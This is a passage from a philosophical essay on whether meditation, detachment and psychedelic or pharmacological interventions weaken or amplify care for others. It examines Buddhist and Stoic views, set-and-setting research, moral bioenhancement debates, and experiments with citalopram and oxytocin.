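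Nietzsche also gives a reason to doubt the second premise. He holds that human beings would rather will nothingness than not will at all. On his account, ascetics still desire something, namely power over life itself, and they enjoy their own pain as proof that they are winning. If so, people who appear detached may have exchanged ordinary desires for a desire to master themselves. They might still neglect other people, but the cause would be this new preoccupation, and they would still have craving in the Buddhist sense.

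Nietzsche repeats a story that the Buddha, on hearing of his son's birth, said that a shackle had been forged for him. Nietzsche does not use the story against the Buddha, as a critic of detachment might. He thinks every philosopher avoids marriage because it gets in the way of his work. He also considers great pity for humanity a danger, and wants healthy people kept away from the sick, not employed as their doctors. His criticism of asceticism is therefore of limited use to anyone who wants to protect care for others. He offers it as an interpretation, without cases that could test it.

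### Helping without being hurt

Epictetus argued that distress does not prove love. His discourse *Of natural affection* reports his conversation with a father who was so miserable about his sick daughter that he ran away and stayed away until he heard she had recovered. The father says he acted naturally. Epictetus asks whether the girl's mother, nurse and teacher, who also loved her, should have left too, leaving her alone. He then asks whether the father, if he were ill, would want his family to love him in that way. The father admits he would not, and Epictetus concludes that running away was not affectionate.

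Singer would call the father's condition empathic distress. Her training experiment supports Epictetus on one point, that people can feel concern for someone without sharing their pain. But the experiment measured how people felt while they watched videos of strangers. A person can feel warm and calm at a bedside and still be heartbroken if the patient dies. The experiment therefore does not show that people can feel concern without being disposed to grieve, which is what a critic of the first premise needs to show.

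The father's story also fits Aristotle's view better than Epictetus's. The mother and the nurse stayed, and nothing in the conversation suggests that they had trained themselves to be calm. They may have been just as frightened as he was. The father needed to be less overwhelmed, and he could have been without becoming less attached to his daughter.

Some of this disagreement is about words. Nussbaum's interviewer suggested a Buddhist kind of compassion without attachment or aversion, and she agreed that people could have such an attitude of concern but said it would not really be an emotion. Whether to call it care is partly a matter of definition, but it is a factual question whether people who have it behave differently from people who are indifferent.

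On a single visit, equanimity and indifference might look the same. Epictetus's visitor says the right things and even groans, but someone who was merely polite could do that too. The difference should appear over months. Someone with equanimity would come back, notice that the patient had stopped eating, and try something else when the first remedy failed. An indifferent person would do only what he was asked. Most people are prompted to do more by worry, so a practice that removes worry has to replace it with another motive. In the Buddhist account, that motive is the wholesome wish to act (chanda). Sarah, who sweeps because she wants the floor clean, should notice the dirt without her mother pointing it out.

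### The dispute over the arahant

Buddhists have disagreed about whether people who end their craving do enough for others. In the oldest texts, the ideal is the arahant (arhat in Sanskrit), a person who has ended craving. Mahāyāna Buddhists, whose scriptures appeared some centuries later, preferred the bodhisattva and often accused arahants of seeking only their own release. The *Lotus Sūtra*, one of their best-known texts, compares the arahants' nirvāṇa to a hired labourer's wages.

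Mahāyāna critics also wanted to end craving, so their complaint differs from the argument from grief. They thought ending it was not enough to make someone work for all beings. A bodhisattva therefore vows to do so, and trains himself to see every being as his mother, father, brother or sister. The exercise depends on ordinary family attachment, which somewhat supports Aristotle's point about where strong care comes from.

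In *Arahants, Bodhisattvas, and Buddhas*, Bhikkhu Bodhi, a Theravāda monk who lived for six years in Chinese Mahāyāna monasteries, defends the arahants. He points out that the Buddha was himself an arahant, whose craving had ended before he began to teach, and that the Buddha sent his disciples out to teach "out of compassion for the world". One of them, Puṇṇa, risked his life to teach in a region with a violent reputation. Bodhi's modern examples include the Thai monk Ajahn Maha Boowa, who had a reputation as an arahant and at 93 supported sixty hospitals and visited their patients, and more than 200 Sri Lankan monks who each donated a kidney.

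These cases refute the claim that people who follow the arahant ideal never help anyone, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when craving ends. Bodhi does not suggest that the kidney donors were arahants, and the donors live in a religious culture that praises giving. Famous teachers are also a biased sample, since a monk who became an arahant and stayed in the forest would have left no record.

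Bodhi concedes that the standard description of an arahant focuses on that person's own liberation, while the description of the Buddha focuses on what he did for others. Bodhi also concedes that most of the encouragement to help others in the early texts comes from the Buddha's instructions to his disciples. According to those texts, the Buddha sought liberation mainly for himself, and after finding it he was at first inclined to "dwell at ease" and not teach. He changed his mind when a god, Brahmā Sahampati, pleaded with him. Bodhi warns against concluding that the Buddha might really have stayed silent, because other passages imply that he had prepared for the role over many lives.

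Taken at face value, the story is a problem for both sides. The Buddha had no craving left and still responded to an appeal on behalf of others, so his compassion had survived. But he needed the appeal, and a defender of the view that weakening desire weakens care can say that someone who cares without worrying will help when asked but be slow to act otherwise. The texts were written by followers, so they are better evidence of what early Buddhists thought a person without craving would do than of what such a person does.

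### Observations that would separate the two views

Defenders of both views expect trained people to be calmer, so evidence of calm doesn't favor either view. The views differ most on how trained people will treat those they were already close to. If the loss view is right, those ties should weaken, and trained people should miss their families less, forget the date of a sister's operation, and stop helping sooner during someone's long illness. If the liberation view is right, they should become less possessive and no less reliable. Relatives and friends would be better judges of this than the trained people, who may mistake their own indifference for peace.

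Researchers could also compare people within one course, measuring separately how upset they become when someone suffers and how much losing that person would matter to them. Defenders of both views can accept that people help more when they become less upset. But the loss view would gain support if the people whose concern about losing someone fell most also did less for others, especially when no one asked or was watching. If they did as much as before, the first premise might still be true as a claim about what care is, but its truth would matter much less to the people who depend on them.

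Guilt offers another way to test whether weakening desire also weakens care for others, since people feel guilty only if they mind having hurt someone. A drop in guilt after meditation would fit this view if people also became less willing to make amends. Emotional blunting on antidepressants is a useful comparison because the pills come without any teaching about kindness. In every case, researchers would have to follow the same people from before the change, because people who are already detached may be more likely to sign up for a retreat.

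The result could also be mixed, with trained people doing more for strangers and less for their families. Some Stoics would have approved of this, since their ideal Cynic philosopher did not marry. Heating bathwater for a baby and finding school supplies for older children would have left him no time to look after everyone else.

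## The view that these methods strengthen whatever values a person already has

On the amplifier view, meditating or taking a psychedelic drug makes a kind person kinder and a selfish person more selfish. Defenders of the liberation and loss views, by contrast, think weakening desire changes most people in the same direction, though they disagree about which direction. The amplifier view could also apply to groups, whose members might become more committed to whatever the group already believed. If this view is right, whether these methods increase concern for others depends on who uses them and with whom.

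### Grof's nonspecific amplifier

The term comes from research on LSD, a psychedelic that alters perception, emotion and the sense of self. In *Heuristic Value of LSD Research* (1975), the psychiatrist Stanislav Grof reports that he searched more than 3,800 session records for a symptom that LSD always produced and found none. Most people had visual changes, but some had none even at high doses. Dilated pupils, which many therapists took as a sign that the drug was working, were sometimes absent too. One student with a severe obsessive-compulsive disorder took 1,500 micrograms, about fifteen times the dose in some recent experiments. When the effect should have peaked, he felt bored, ate some bread and wanted to play chess.

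Grof concluded that LSD is a "powerful unspecific amplifier or catalyst" of processes in the brain. It intensifies emotions, memories and old symptoms, and which ones come up depends on the patient, the therapist and the circumstances. He does not say that it amplifies values. That claim needs separate evidence, because a drug that brings back the pain of an old operation may have no effect on the patient's generosity.

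Grof observed that when the same person took LSD repeatedly, each session was usually very different from the others. This counts somewhat against the wider claim, because people's values are fairly stable from week to week. If LSD mainly amplified those values, one person's sessions should have been more alike. Grof could reply that different unconscious material came up each time, but that explanation would fit almost any session. To test the amplifier view, researchers would have to measure people's values beforehand and use them to predict what happens.

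### Set and setting

Psychedelic researchers call the circumstances that shape a drug's effects "set and setting". Set is what a person brings, including personality, preparation, expectations and intentions, and setting is the physical, social and cultural environment. Hartogsohn (2017), in *Constructing drug effects*, traces the phrase to a 1961 paper by the Harvard psychologist Timothy Leary, but finds the idea among hashish users in nineteenth-century Paris. The poet Baudelaire advised them to clear their schedules before taking the drug, because any thought of duty would poison the pleasure.

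In the 1950s, two groups of researchers gave people LSD and reported opposite effects. Psychiatrists who thought the drug imitated psychosis often gave it to hospital patients who had little choice about taking part. They told patients to expect a few hours of madness and put them through long series of tests under fluorescent lights. They reported that LSD caused anxiety and insisted that nobody wanted to take it twice. Therapists who used it to help patients reported that it expanded awareness, and their patients kept asking for more. Hartogsohn attributes the difference to set and setting, meaning a person's mindset and surroundings. That probably explains much of the difference, though the two groups may also have studied different kinds of people.

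Langlitz, Dyck and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Psychopharmacology Needs Moral Inquiry*, ask whether psychedelics amplify people's own values or favour particular ones. In their historical examples, members of the American counterculture took psychedelics to free themselves from their society, while young Huichol people ate peyote, a cactus containing mescaline, to become full members of theirs. Some users in the 1960s felt universal love, but some Amazonian societies used psychedelics in rituals to prepare for violent conflict with other groups. Users' politics have ranged from anti-authoritarian to far right.

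These cases are good evidence that psychedelics do not impose one morality on everyone. They are weaker evidence that the drugs amplify existing values, since a man who takes a drug before a raid was presumably going anyway, and the ritual might have stirred him up without the drug. Langlitz and colleagues want to revive the anthropologist Anthony Wallace's 1950s proposal to test the same drug at the same dose under different cultural conditions. Systematic research on set and setting is scarce, according to *Pharmacological, neural, and psychological mechanisms underlying psychedelics* (van Elk and Yaden, 2022).

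### The mindful sniper

The corresponding claim about meditation is that it is a skill people can use for good or bad ends. Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018) report in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* that companies and armies have adopted mindfulness to make employees and soldiers more effective. Traditional practitioners worry that mindfulness without ethical teaching can be the wrong kind, such as that of a sniper who is fully aware of his body, feelings, thoughts and intentions before he shoots and kills someone.

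Meditation may make the sniper better at killing his target without making him want to kill any more than he did before. Improving his skill is not quite the same as strengthening his values, but the result for other people is similar, because either way meditation increases the effect of a person's existing aims.

The waiting-room experiment by Lim and colleagues seems to count against this view, since their meditation course did not mention kindness and participants still gave up their seats more often. A defender can answer that most students already believe they should give a seat to a woman on crutches, and that three weeks of meditation made them more likely to act on that belief. Researchers would need to study people whose existing aims differ to tell the two explanations apart. Some have compared people who think of themselves as independent with people who think of themselves in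 terms of their relationships.

The sniper is also imaginary. The example shows that a person can pay close attention and still do harm, which few people would deny, but it doesn't show that the sniper would be just as willing to shoot after months of attending closely to his own feelings.

### Loosening beliefs

According to an influential theory set out in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (Carhart-Harris and Friston, 2019), psychedelics may make beliefs easier to change. The theory assumes that the brain constantly predicts its own input. Higher levels of the brain hold general expectations, such as beliefs about what kind of person one is, and send predictions to lower levels. The lower levels send back errors, which are the differences between the predictions and the actual input. How far an error changes an expectation depends on the weight, or "precision", of each. Precision corresponds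 roughly to how confident a person feels.

Psychedelics stimulate a type of serotonin receptor that is especially common in high-level brain regions. According to the REBUS ("relaxed beliefs under psychedelics") theory, this reduces the precision of high-level expectations, so prediction errors that would normally have little effect can change those expectations.

Relaxing a belief makes a change in it larger but doesn't determine the direction, as a weighted average with invented numbers illustrates. A man rates the trustworthiness of strangers at 2 out of 10, and something in his session suggests that it is 8. If his old belief has a weight of 9 and the new evidence a weight of 1, he moves to (9 × 2 + 1 × 8) ÷ 10 = 2.6. If the drug cuts the weight of the old belief to 1, the same evidence moves him to 5. But if the evidence had suggested 0, the drug would have left him more distrustful,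 at 1 rather than 1.8.

Carhart-Harris and Friston compare the process to annealing, in which a metalworker heats metal and lets it cool slowly. As the drug wears off, beliefs become firm again, perhaps in a new form. In *On the meaning of “plasticity” in neuroscience and mental health research*, Carhart-Harris, Zeifman and colleagues (2026) add that heat makes metal workable but does not shape it. They propose an experiment in which people take either psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, or a placebo. Some people in each group would have music and compassionate care, while others would be in an ordinary medical room. If psilocybin only makes people changeable, the responses of those who take it in the ordinary room should vary widely, with no consistent direction, and responses to the placebo should vary less.

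The evidence does not fit very well with the idea that psychedelics only loosen beliefs. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* reports that users moved, on average, away from the belief that everything is physical, and became more confident in some alternatives, such as the belief that mind is present throughout nature. Annealing could explain the added confidence, but not why so many people moved in the same direction. Blaise (2026), in *These aren't the beliefs you're looking for*, makes a similar objection about therapy. If psychedelics only loosened beliefs, they could make patients worse as easily as better, yet most trials report improvement. Blaise thinks the positive feelings common in psychedelic sessions determine the direction of the change.

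### The influence of feelings and other people

McGovern, Leptourgos and colleagues (2022) offer a rival account in *Do psychedelics change beliefs?*, arguing that psychedelics may change how much people's beliefs depend on their feelings and on what others suggest. They also think that earlier beliefs, including beliefs about what psychedelics do, may influence both the session and its lasting effects. In *Therapeutic benefit versus epistemic risk*, Borkel, Rojas-Hernández and colleagues (2025) propose a related hypothesis that psychedelics change what people accept as a good reason to believe something. A vivid vision, for instance, might come to count as proof.

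A woman might feel overwhelming love during a session and hear her guide say that all people are one family. According to REBUS, the drug has weakened her old beliefs, so she should also be more open to other kinds of evidence, such as a dull table of figures. If the drug has instead increased the influence of feelings and suggestions, the love and the guide's words should affect her much more than the table.

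*A neurobiological perspective on social influence* counts only three studies of psychedelics and suggestibility. The earliest had ten volunteers. According to *Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and “Entactogens”*, LSD raised their scores on one measure but not another.

In *LSD-induced increases in social adaptation to opinions similar to one's own*, Duerler, Schilbach and colleagues (2020) had 24 volunteers rate pictures, see a group's ratings and then rate the pictures again. On LSD, people's ratings moved further towards the group's than they did on a placebo, but only when the group's ratings were already close to their own. This experiment cannot show whether moral opinions behave in the same way. If they do, a mildly generous person who takes LSD among generous people might become more generous, while a miser would not change because his views would be too far from theirs.

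*Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission*, which draws on field research, concludes that ritual use strongly helps to pass on a group's beliefs. But it rejects the comparison with brainwashing, because participants reflect on those beliefs and often remain ambivalent about them.

### Amplifying, loosening and suggestibility

People who say that a drug "amplifies" someone's values may mean that it strengthens those values, makes them easier to change, or makes the person suggestible. To distinguish between these claims, researchers could measure how much each participant gives to strangers, then randomly assign participants to a guide who praises generosity or one who praises self-reliance.

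If the drug strengthens existing values, generous people should give more afterwards and ungenerous people less, whichever guide they had. If it loosens values, people's earlier giving should predict their later giving less well, and some ungenerous people should become generous. If it makes people suggestible, participants with the same guide should become more alike, and the two groups should differ more from each other. Loosening and suggestibility partly overlap, since a suggestion can change a loosened belief. A drug could also have several of these effects at once, and *Psychedelic unselfing* lists suggestibility, culture and changes in emotion among the possible causes of a change in values.

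Self-reports do not settle whether these methods strengthen existing values. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* quotes a participant in a smoking-cessation trial who said, "I don't think I changed my values, just remembered more of them." This sounds like amplification, but Langlitz and colleagues warn that psychedelics can make people more suggestible while giving them a strong sense of having seen the truth for themselves. A value that came from a therapist could therefore feel like one the participant had remembered.

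Smokers who want to quit are also a problem for the claim that the amplification is "nonspecific". They want to smoke, and they have a second-order desire to stop wanting to. A drug that strengthened everything would strengthen both desires. Yet Blaise describes a pilot study in which 80 percent of smokers were abstinent six months after psilocybin and therapy aimed at quitting. The study had no placebo, so it is uncertain how much the drug contributed. But if it did help, it strengthened one desire relative to the other, perhaps because the therapy supported quitting. The more plausible form of the amplifier view may be that these methods strengthen the values people endorse, or the ones their surroundings favour, at the expense of the rest.

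### What an average can hide

Most studies compare average scores, and an average can hide the pattern that the amplifier view predicts. Suppose that before a practice Mark gives strangers 10 dollars and Ruth gives 40.

| | Mark gives | Ruth gives | Average | Gap | Gap ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 40 | 25 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Uniform rise (5 dollars each) | 15 | 45 | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |
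| Proportional rise (20 percent each) | 12 | 48 | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Spreading apart | 5 | 45 | 25 | 40 | 1.6 |

An ordinary amplifier multiplies whatever goes into it, which would produce the proportional rise. But if Mark gives little because he values keeping his money, strengthening that value should make him give less, and the gap between his giving and Ruth's should widen. Mark then gives half as much as before, but Ruth's increase offsets his decrease, so the average is still 25. A study that reported only this average could not distinguish the practice from one that did nothing. A larger sample would not help, because with a thousand people like each of them the average would still be 25, and the researchers would be more confident that the practice had no effect.

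The average also depends on who signs up. If a study recruits three people like Ruth and one like Mark, and their giving diverges in the same way, the average rises from 32.50 to 35 dollars. Readers might conclude that the practice makes people generous, even though it made one person in four less generous. *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* reports that psilocybin raised self-rated concern for others, on average, more than a placebo did. The drug may have made nearly everyone more caring, or it may have strengthened a concern that most of the volunteers already had.

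Researchers can learn more by reporting how widely the scores spread. Howes and Chapman (2024), in *Understanding variability*, imagine two antidepressants that both beat a placebo by two points on average. About 7 percent of patients on the drug with less variable effects improve by at least eight points more than they would on placebo, compared with about 27 percent on the other drug. Howes and Chapman also recommend dividing the spread by the average, because scores often spread out as they rise. In the example, this ratio stays at 1.2 when the spread grows in proportion to the average, but increases to 1.6 when the spread grows faster.

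Even the spread of donations does not show who became more generous and who became less. If Mark, the miser, ended up giving 45 dollars and Ruth 5, the average and the gap would be the same as if Mark gave 5 and Ruth 45, but Mark would have become generous, as the loosening claim allows. Researchers therefore need each person's scores before and after, and the same scores from a control group. They need the control group because people who score very high or very low once tend to score closer to the middle the next time, just by chance, and this could hide a real spreading apart.

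Randomised trials have limits here too. *Beyond Conditional Averages* (2022) shows that if the spread of outcomes differs between treated and untreated people, the treatment must have affected some people differently from others, but that calculating how much the effects varied requires an assumption the trial cannot test. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* finds that single trials usually miss such differences unless they are very large.

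A practice that strengthened whatever values people already had would spread them further apart, which would also be unusual. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* compared the treatment and control arms of 208 trials and estimated that treatment reduced the variance of patients' outcomes by about 11 percent. But medical treatments often bring sick people back towards a normal range, and a practice that acts on healthy people's values might not.

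## The proposal to make people more moral with drugs

Supporters of moral bioenhancement hope for drugs or other biological treatments that would improve people's motives or conduct, whatever they were like before. Forsberg and Douglas's *Moral enhancement* gives the examples of drugs that reduce aggression, suppress unconscious racial bias or increase empathy. A drug that only strengthened people's existing values would be a poor way to improve selfish people. Some philosophers defend moral bioenhancement as something individuals may choose for themselves, and others think humanity urgently needs it.

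### The argument from dangerous technology

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, make the case for urgency. Their argument has seven steps:

1. Causing great harm is easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Modern weapons could let a few people end all worthwhile life on Earth.
3. Humans evolved in small groups with simple tools, so their altruism and sense of justice mostly stop at the edge of their own group.
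4. In a huge population, some people will want to use such weapons, even if they are a tiny fraction of the whole.
5. Despite moral education, people have improved little since the time of Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, while technology has advanced enormously.
6. Altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, so biological treatments could in principle strengthen them.
7. So scientists should look for such treatments, and people should use them alongside education.

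To support the first step, Persson and Savulescu point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card.

Persson and Savulescu admit that the treatments do not exist yet and may come too late. Critics have accused them of wanting to delay research into making people cleverer until people are also kinder. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese object that such a delay would hold up moral enhancement too. Persson and Savulescu reply that they want both kinds of research at once, since finding treatments that make people more moral will take good science.

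The fourth step is harder to defend. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon that could kill everyone. In a population of eight billion, that is 8,000 people. A drug that reformed half of them would leave 4,000, and if none of them took it, all 8,000 would remain, however kind everyone else became. Persson and Savulescu could answer that a kinder majority would vote for tighter controls on weapons and laboratories. That is plausible, but the drug would then have to make ordinary people care more about strangers and future generations, which is a different effect from making a violent man less violent.

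### Weakening the emotions that get in the way

Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defends the more modest claim that individuals may sometimes use drugs to improve their own motives. Philosophers disagree about which motives are good. Some favour sympathy and others reasoning, and more sympathy would not help someone who already has too much. Douglas avoids this dispute by looking for emotions that interfere with every motive that could plausibly count as good. He calls these counter-moral emotions and suggests that racial aversion and impulsive aggression often qualify. Racial aversion can bias a person's reasoning and limit their sympathy, so weakening it should be an improvement on either view.

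In a later paper, *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011), Douglas gives the example of James, a judge who grew up among racists. James knows that his emotional reactions still lead him to recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants, and he could take a drug that would reduce the bias. Ameisen also wanted to be rid of a reaction that made him worse at looking after other people. Douglas assumes that the person chooses the drug freely, for good reasons, and that it has no side effects, which is rarely true of real drugs.

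Like the liberation view, Douglas's approach removes an obstacle so that better motives can take over. It therefore depends on those motives already being there. If James had no interest in treating defendants fairly, weakening his aversion might leave him indifferent to them.

### The freedom to fall

The best-known critic of these proposals is the British philosopher John Harris (not the Harris who wrote about Śāntideva). In *Moral enhancement and freedom*, he says that the only reliable methods of moral improvement are old ones such as upbringing and education. He borrows from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks the ability to be good is worthless without the freedom to be bad, and he says he would not give up that freedom even to survive.

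Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If people can be free even when prior causes fully determine whether they do what they think is good, a treatment that makes them do it more often takes away no freedom. If people are free only because nothing fully determines what they do, no treatment could completely control them. Either way, Persson and Savulescu say, the treated person would be like someone who is already good. A kind woman may be unable to bring herself to hit a child, but few people would call her less free than a man who can.

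Douglas adds that James would become freer, because the drug would remove something that stops him from judging as he wants to. Frankfurt's account supports this, since James would be moved by the desire he wants to be moved by. Douglas concedes that a drug that gave someone a powerful new urge to donate to charity might restrict their freedom. But he thinks the benefit could outweigh the loss, just as a bystander may rightly stop a murder even though this restricts the murderer's freedom.

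These replies deal with a person's relation to his own desires, and they are weaker against an objection about power over other people. Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that whoever enhances people holds power over them. He relies on Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not being at the mercy of someone else's will, so that a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Sparrow applies this to the "God machine", an imaginary device from Savulescu and Persson's work that would intervene only when someone chose to act immorally. He thinks even people who never triggered it would be less free, because it would always be there. In *Enharrisment*, Persson and Savulescu agree that the machine would undermine freedom and say it is therefore not moral enhancement. They still think it might be justified, because freedom has to be balanced against other values such as well-being.

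So John Harris's objection fails in James's case, because he chooses the drug himself. Sparrow's objection applies to a compulsory programme. The argument from dangerous technology may depend on such a programme, since people who want to destroy the world are unlikely to ask for treatment.

### Who would volunteer

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve various abilities and traits. Participants rated how fundamental 19 traits were to a person's identity. They rated reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness lowest, and mood, self-confidence, empathy and kindness highest, according to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008). The more fundamental they considered a trait, the less willing they were to take a pill for it, and Douglas notes that they were least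 willing to enhance empathy and kindness. Their most common worry was that they would no longer be authentic.

Philosophy, et cetera (2009) argues that some commentators misread this as showing that few people want more empathy. A person can want to be kinder but refuse a pill because the resulting kindness would not feel like their own. Participants became as willing to change fundamental traits as less fundamental ones when advertisements described a drug as enabling people's fundamental selves rather than enhancing them. People who found an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want it legalised, but no more willing to take it themselves.

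A voluntary programme would face a more serious problem if the least kind people were the most reluctant to take the drugs. The survey does not show this, but there is reason to expect it, because people usually need some care for others before they want to care more. James wants the drug because he already minds being unfair. A judge who was pleased with his prejudice would be like Frankfurt's willing addict and would see nothing to treat. Some cruel people might still volunteer for selfish reasons, such as to stop losing jobs because of their temper.

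If only some people improve, others may also take advantage of them. Douglas imagines two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who agree to limit their catch so that stocks can recover. Jim is self-interested and knows Jack's motives. If he expects Jack to overfish, he scores 5 by keeping to the limit and 1 by overfishing too, since stocks would then collapse. If he expects Jack to keep his word, he scores 10 by keeping to the limit and 11 by overfishing. So making Jack more honest leads Jim to cheat. But if Jim scored only 9 for cheating an honest partner, Jack's honesty would encourage him to cooperate. The effect on other people therefore depends on their incentives as well as on the motives of the person who takes the drug. Douglas concludes that one person's improvement is unlikely to increase cheating overall.

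### Who would choose the target

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) argues that if humans are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu say, those who design the programme will build their own faults into it. Waiting until people are better before designing it would not work either, because nobody should start altering people without a plan.

This proves less than it seems to, because parents and teachers are morally imperfect too, and they sometimes bring up children who are better than they are. But children can later argue with their parents' values, whereas a drug, like the woman's long retreat, might change the standard people use to judge it.

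Douglas takes the problem seriously and gives the example of Heinrich Himmler, who helped organise the Holocaust. Himmler thought that morality required killing Jews, so he would have regarded suppressing sympathy for them as moral improvement. Douglas also describes the work of José Delgado, a Yale physiologist who altered behaviour with electrodes in the brain. In 1969 Delgado hoped his methods would help produce a "less cruel, happier, and better man". Within months other scientists were proposing brain stimulation to stop civil rights riots, and some later used it to try to "cure" homosexuality.

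Douglas replies that not all attempts to change emotions directly have gone so badly. Parents reward children for sharing, and some aggressive people avoid places where they are likely to get into fights. He thinks only a detailed historical study could show whether such attempts usually make people worse. His two examples are reassuring mainly because whoever applies the method knows the person well and can stop. A government treating millions of people would not know them well and could not stop.

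Choosing a target that every plausible moral theory condemns would help, but even aggression is sometimes useful. Douglas accepts that a person may need it to defend someone being attacked in the street. A treatment would therefore have to change an emotion by the right amount in the right circumstances, and the drugs researchers have tested are much less precise.

### Paying to prevent a stranger's pain

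Psychedelics and MDMA are among the candidates, but some of the clearest experiments use ordinary medicines. In two studies reported in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of either a drug or a placebo, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which. One study, with 89 people, tested citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the activity of the chemical messenger serotonin. The other, with 86 people, tested levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine.

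Each volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The money always went to the volunteer. The shocks went to the volunteer in half the choices and to an anonymous stranger in another room in the rest. The experimenters adjusted the shocks so that everyone found them mildly painful. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried it out, so any choice could have real consequences.

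Crockett and colleagues summarised each person's choices with a number, κ (kappa), for how much they disliked causing pain. Leaving out an adjustment for the fact that losses loom larger than gains, the value of choosing more money and more shocks is

(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks.

Someone with a κ of 0 will accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ near 1 will give up a lot of money to prevent one. If money is measured in pounds, a person with a κ of 0.3 is indifferent at about 43p per shock, because 0.7 × 0.43 is roughly 0.3. Each person has one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's.

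On placebo, people in the citalopram study valued avoiding a shock at 35p for themselves and 44p for the stranger. On citalopram, these prices rose to 60p and 73p. Over the whole session, people on the drug chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger. The drug did not change how painful the shocks felt, and differences in mood did not explain the result.

Citalopram made people less willing to hurt either themselves or the stranger, by about the same amount, and did not reliably change the extra weight they gave to the stranger's pain. The stranger clearly benefits, but it would be misleading to call this an increase in compassion. Crockett and colleagues conclude that serotonin affects how people weigh unpleasant outcomes in general. A person who becomes more cautious about all pain will hurt others less, but might also be less willing to suffer for them, for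 example by donating a kidney.

Levodopa had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. It removed people's tendency to spare the stranger more than themselves, and they chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than people on placebo did. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.040), and a direct test of whether the two drugs differed in this respect was not significant (p = 0.152). Crockett and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that levodopa makes people less unsure how bad the shocks are for the stranger and therefore less careful. These differ from the idea that craving crowds out concern for others, which the finding might seem to support because dopamine drives wanting.

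### When less harm means less justice

Earlier experiments make it harder to say whether citalopram improves people. Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, describe one in which people considered dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. Citalopram made them less likely to approve of harming one person to save many. Someone who thinks morality forbids using people in this way would call that an improvement, but a utilitarian, who wants as many people as possible to survive, would call it a decline.

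Citalopram also made people more likely to accept unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Rejecting an unfair offer hurts the proposer but also punishes unfairness. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen both altruism and the sense of justice, but citalopram may make people more reluctant to harm others and less willing to punish injustice. Siegel and Crockett interpret the change more favourably. In another experiment, Crockett's team lowered people's serotonin and found that their brains responded less to fair offers, which suggests that serotonin helps people like fairness while weakening their urge to retaliate.

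In the dilemmas, citalopram had almost no effect on people who scored low on an empathy questionnaire, and a strong effect on those who scored high. The amplifier view predicts this pattern, which counts against using the drug to treat callous people. However, the comparison splits the participants of one small experiment by questionnaire score, and the dilemmas were imaginary, so it needs repeating with real choices. In *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024) found that a drug changed people's choices but not their judgements of harm, which is another reason not to infer conduct from judgements.

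In *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition*, Hobbs, Murphy and colleagues (2020) had volunteers repeatedly choose whether to share points with another player or try to take them all. Those on citalopram cooperated 20 percentage points more often than those on placebo. The study had only 41 volunteers because the pandemic stopped recruitment, and the plausible range for the effect was 2 to 37 percentage points. The other player was a computer simulation, so nobody gained from the extra cooperation.

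### Oxytocin and its replications

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, once looked more promising than either drug. In 2005 Kosfeld and colleagues had men play a game in which an investor could send money to a stranger, the experimenters tripled it, and the stranger decided how much to return. Of the 29 investors given a nasal spray of oxytocin, 13 sent everything they had, compared with 6 of the 29 given a placebo. Later studies contradicted this result. In 2020 Declerck and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the original experiment, repeated it with more than 600 men and found that oxytocin did not increase trust.

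Making people more trusting would be a doubtful goal anyway, since a trusting person is easier to cheat and no less likely to cheat others. Oxytocin's effect on favouritism matters more. De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2011 that the hormone made Dutch men favour their own group, for example by making them more willing to sacrifice a man with a foreign name than one with a Dutch name in imagined dilemmas. If that is right, oxytocin strengthens the bias that Persson and Savulescu consider dangerous. But these experiments were also small, so anyone who doubts the trust result because of its sample should be equally cautious about this one.

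*Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* reports a more recent experiment with 180 healthy young adults and attributes the decrease to stronger feelings of guilt and shame. Vasopressin, a closely related hormone, did not have this effect. The researchers registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. The finding gives some support to the loss view, on which people who stop minding that they have hurt someone will take less care to avoid it. Other laboratories should repeat the experiment, and include victims from groups the participants dislike, before anyone treats the finding as a reason to give people oxytocin.

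### What a successful trial would look like

A fairly simple trial could show that Douglas is right. Researchers could recruit judges who, like James, know they are biased and want to change, then give half of them a drug and half a placebo for a year. The drug would have done what Douglas describes if the gap between sentences for black and white defendants in similar cases shrank only among the judges who took it, and those judges did not become careless or indifferent. They should also still approve of the change some months after stopping the drug, when it can no longer influence their opinion.

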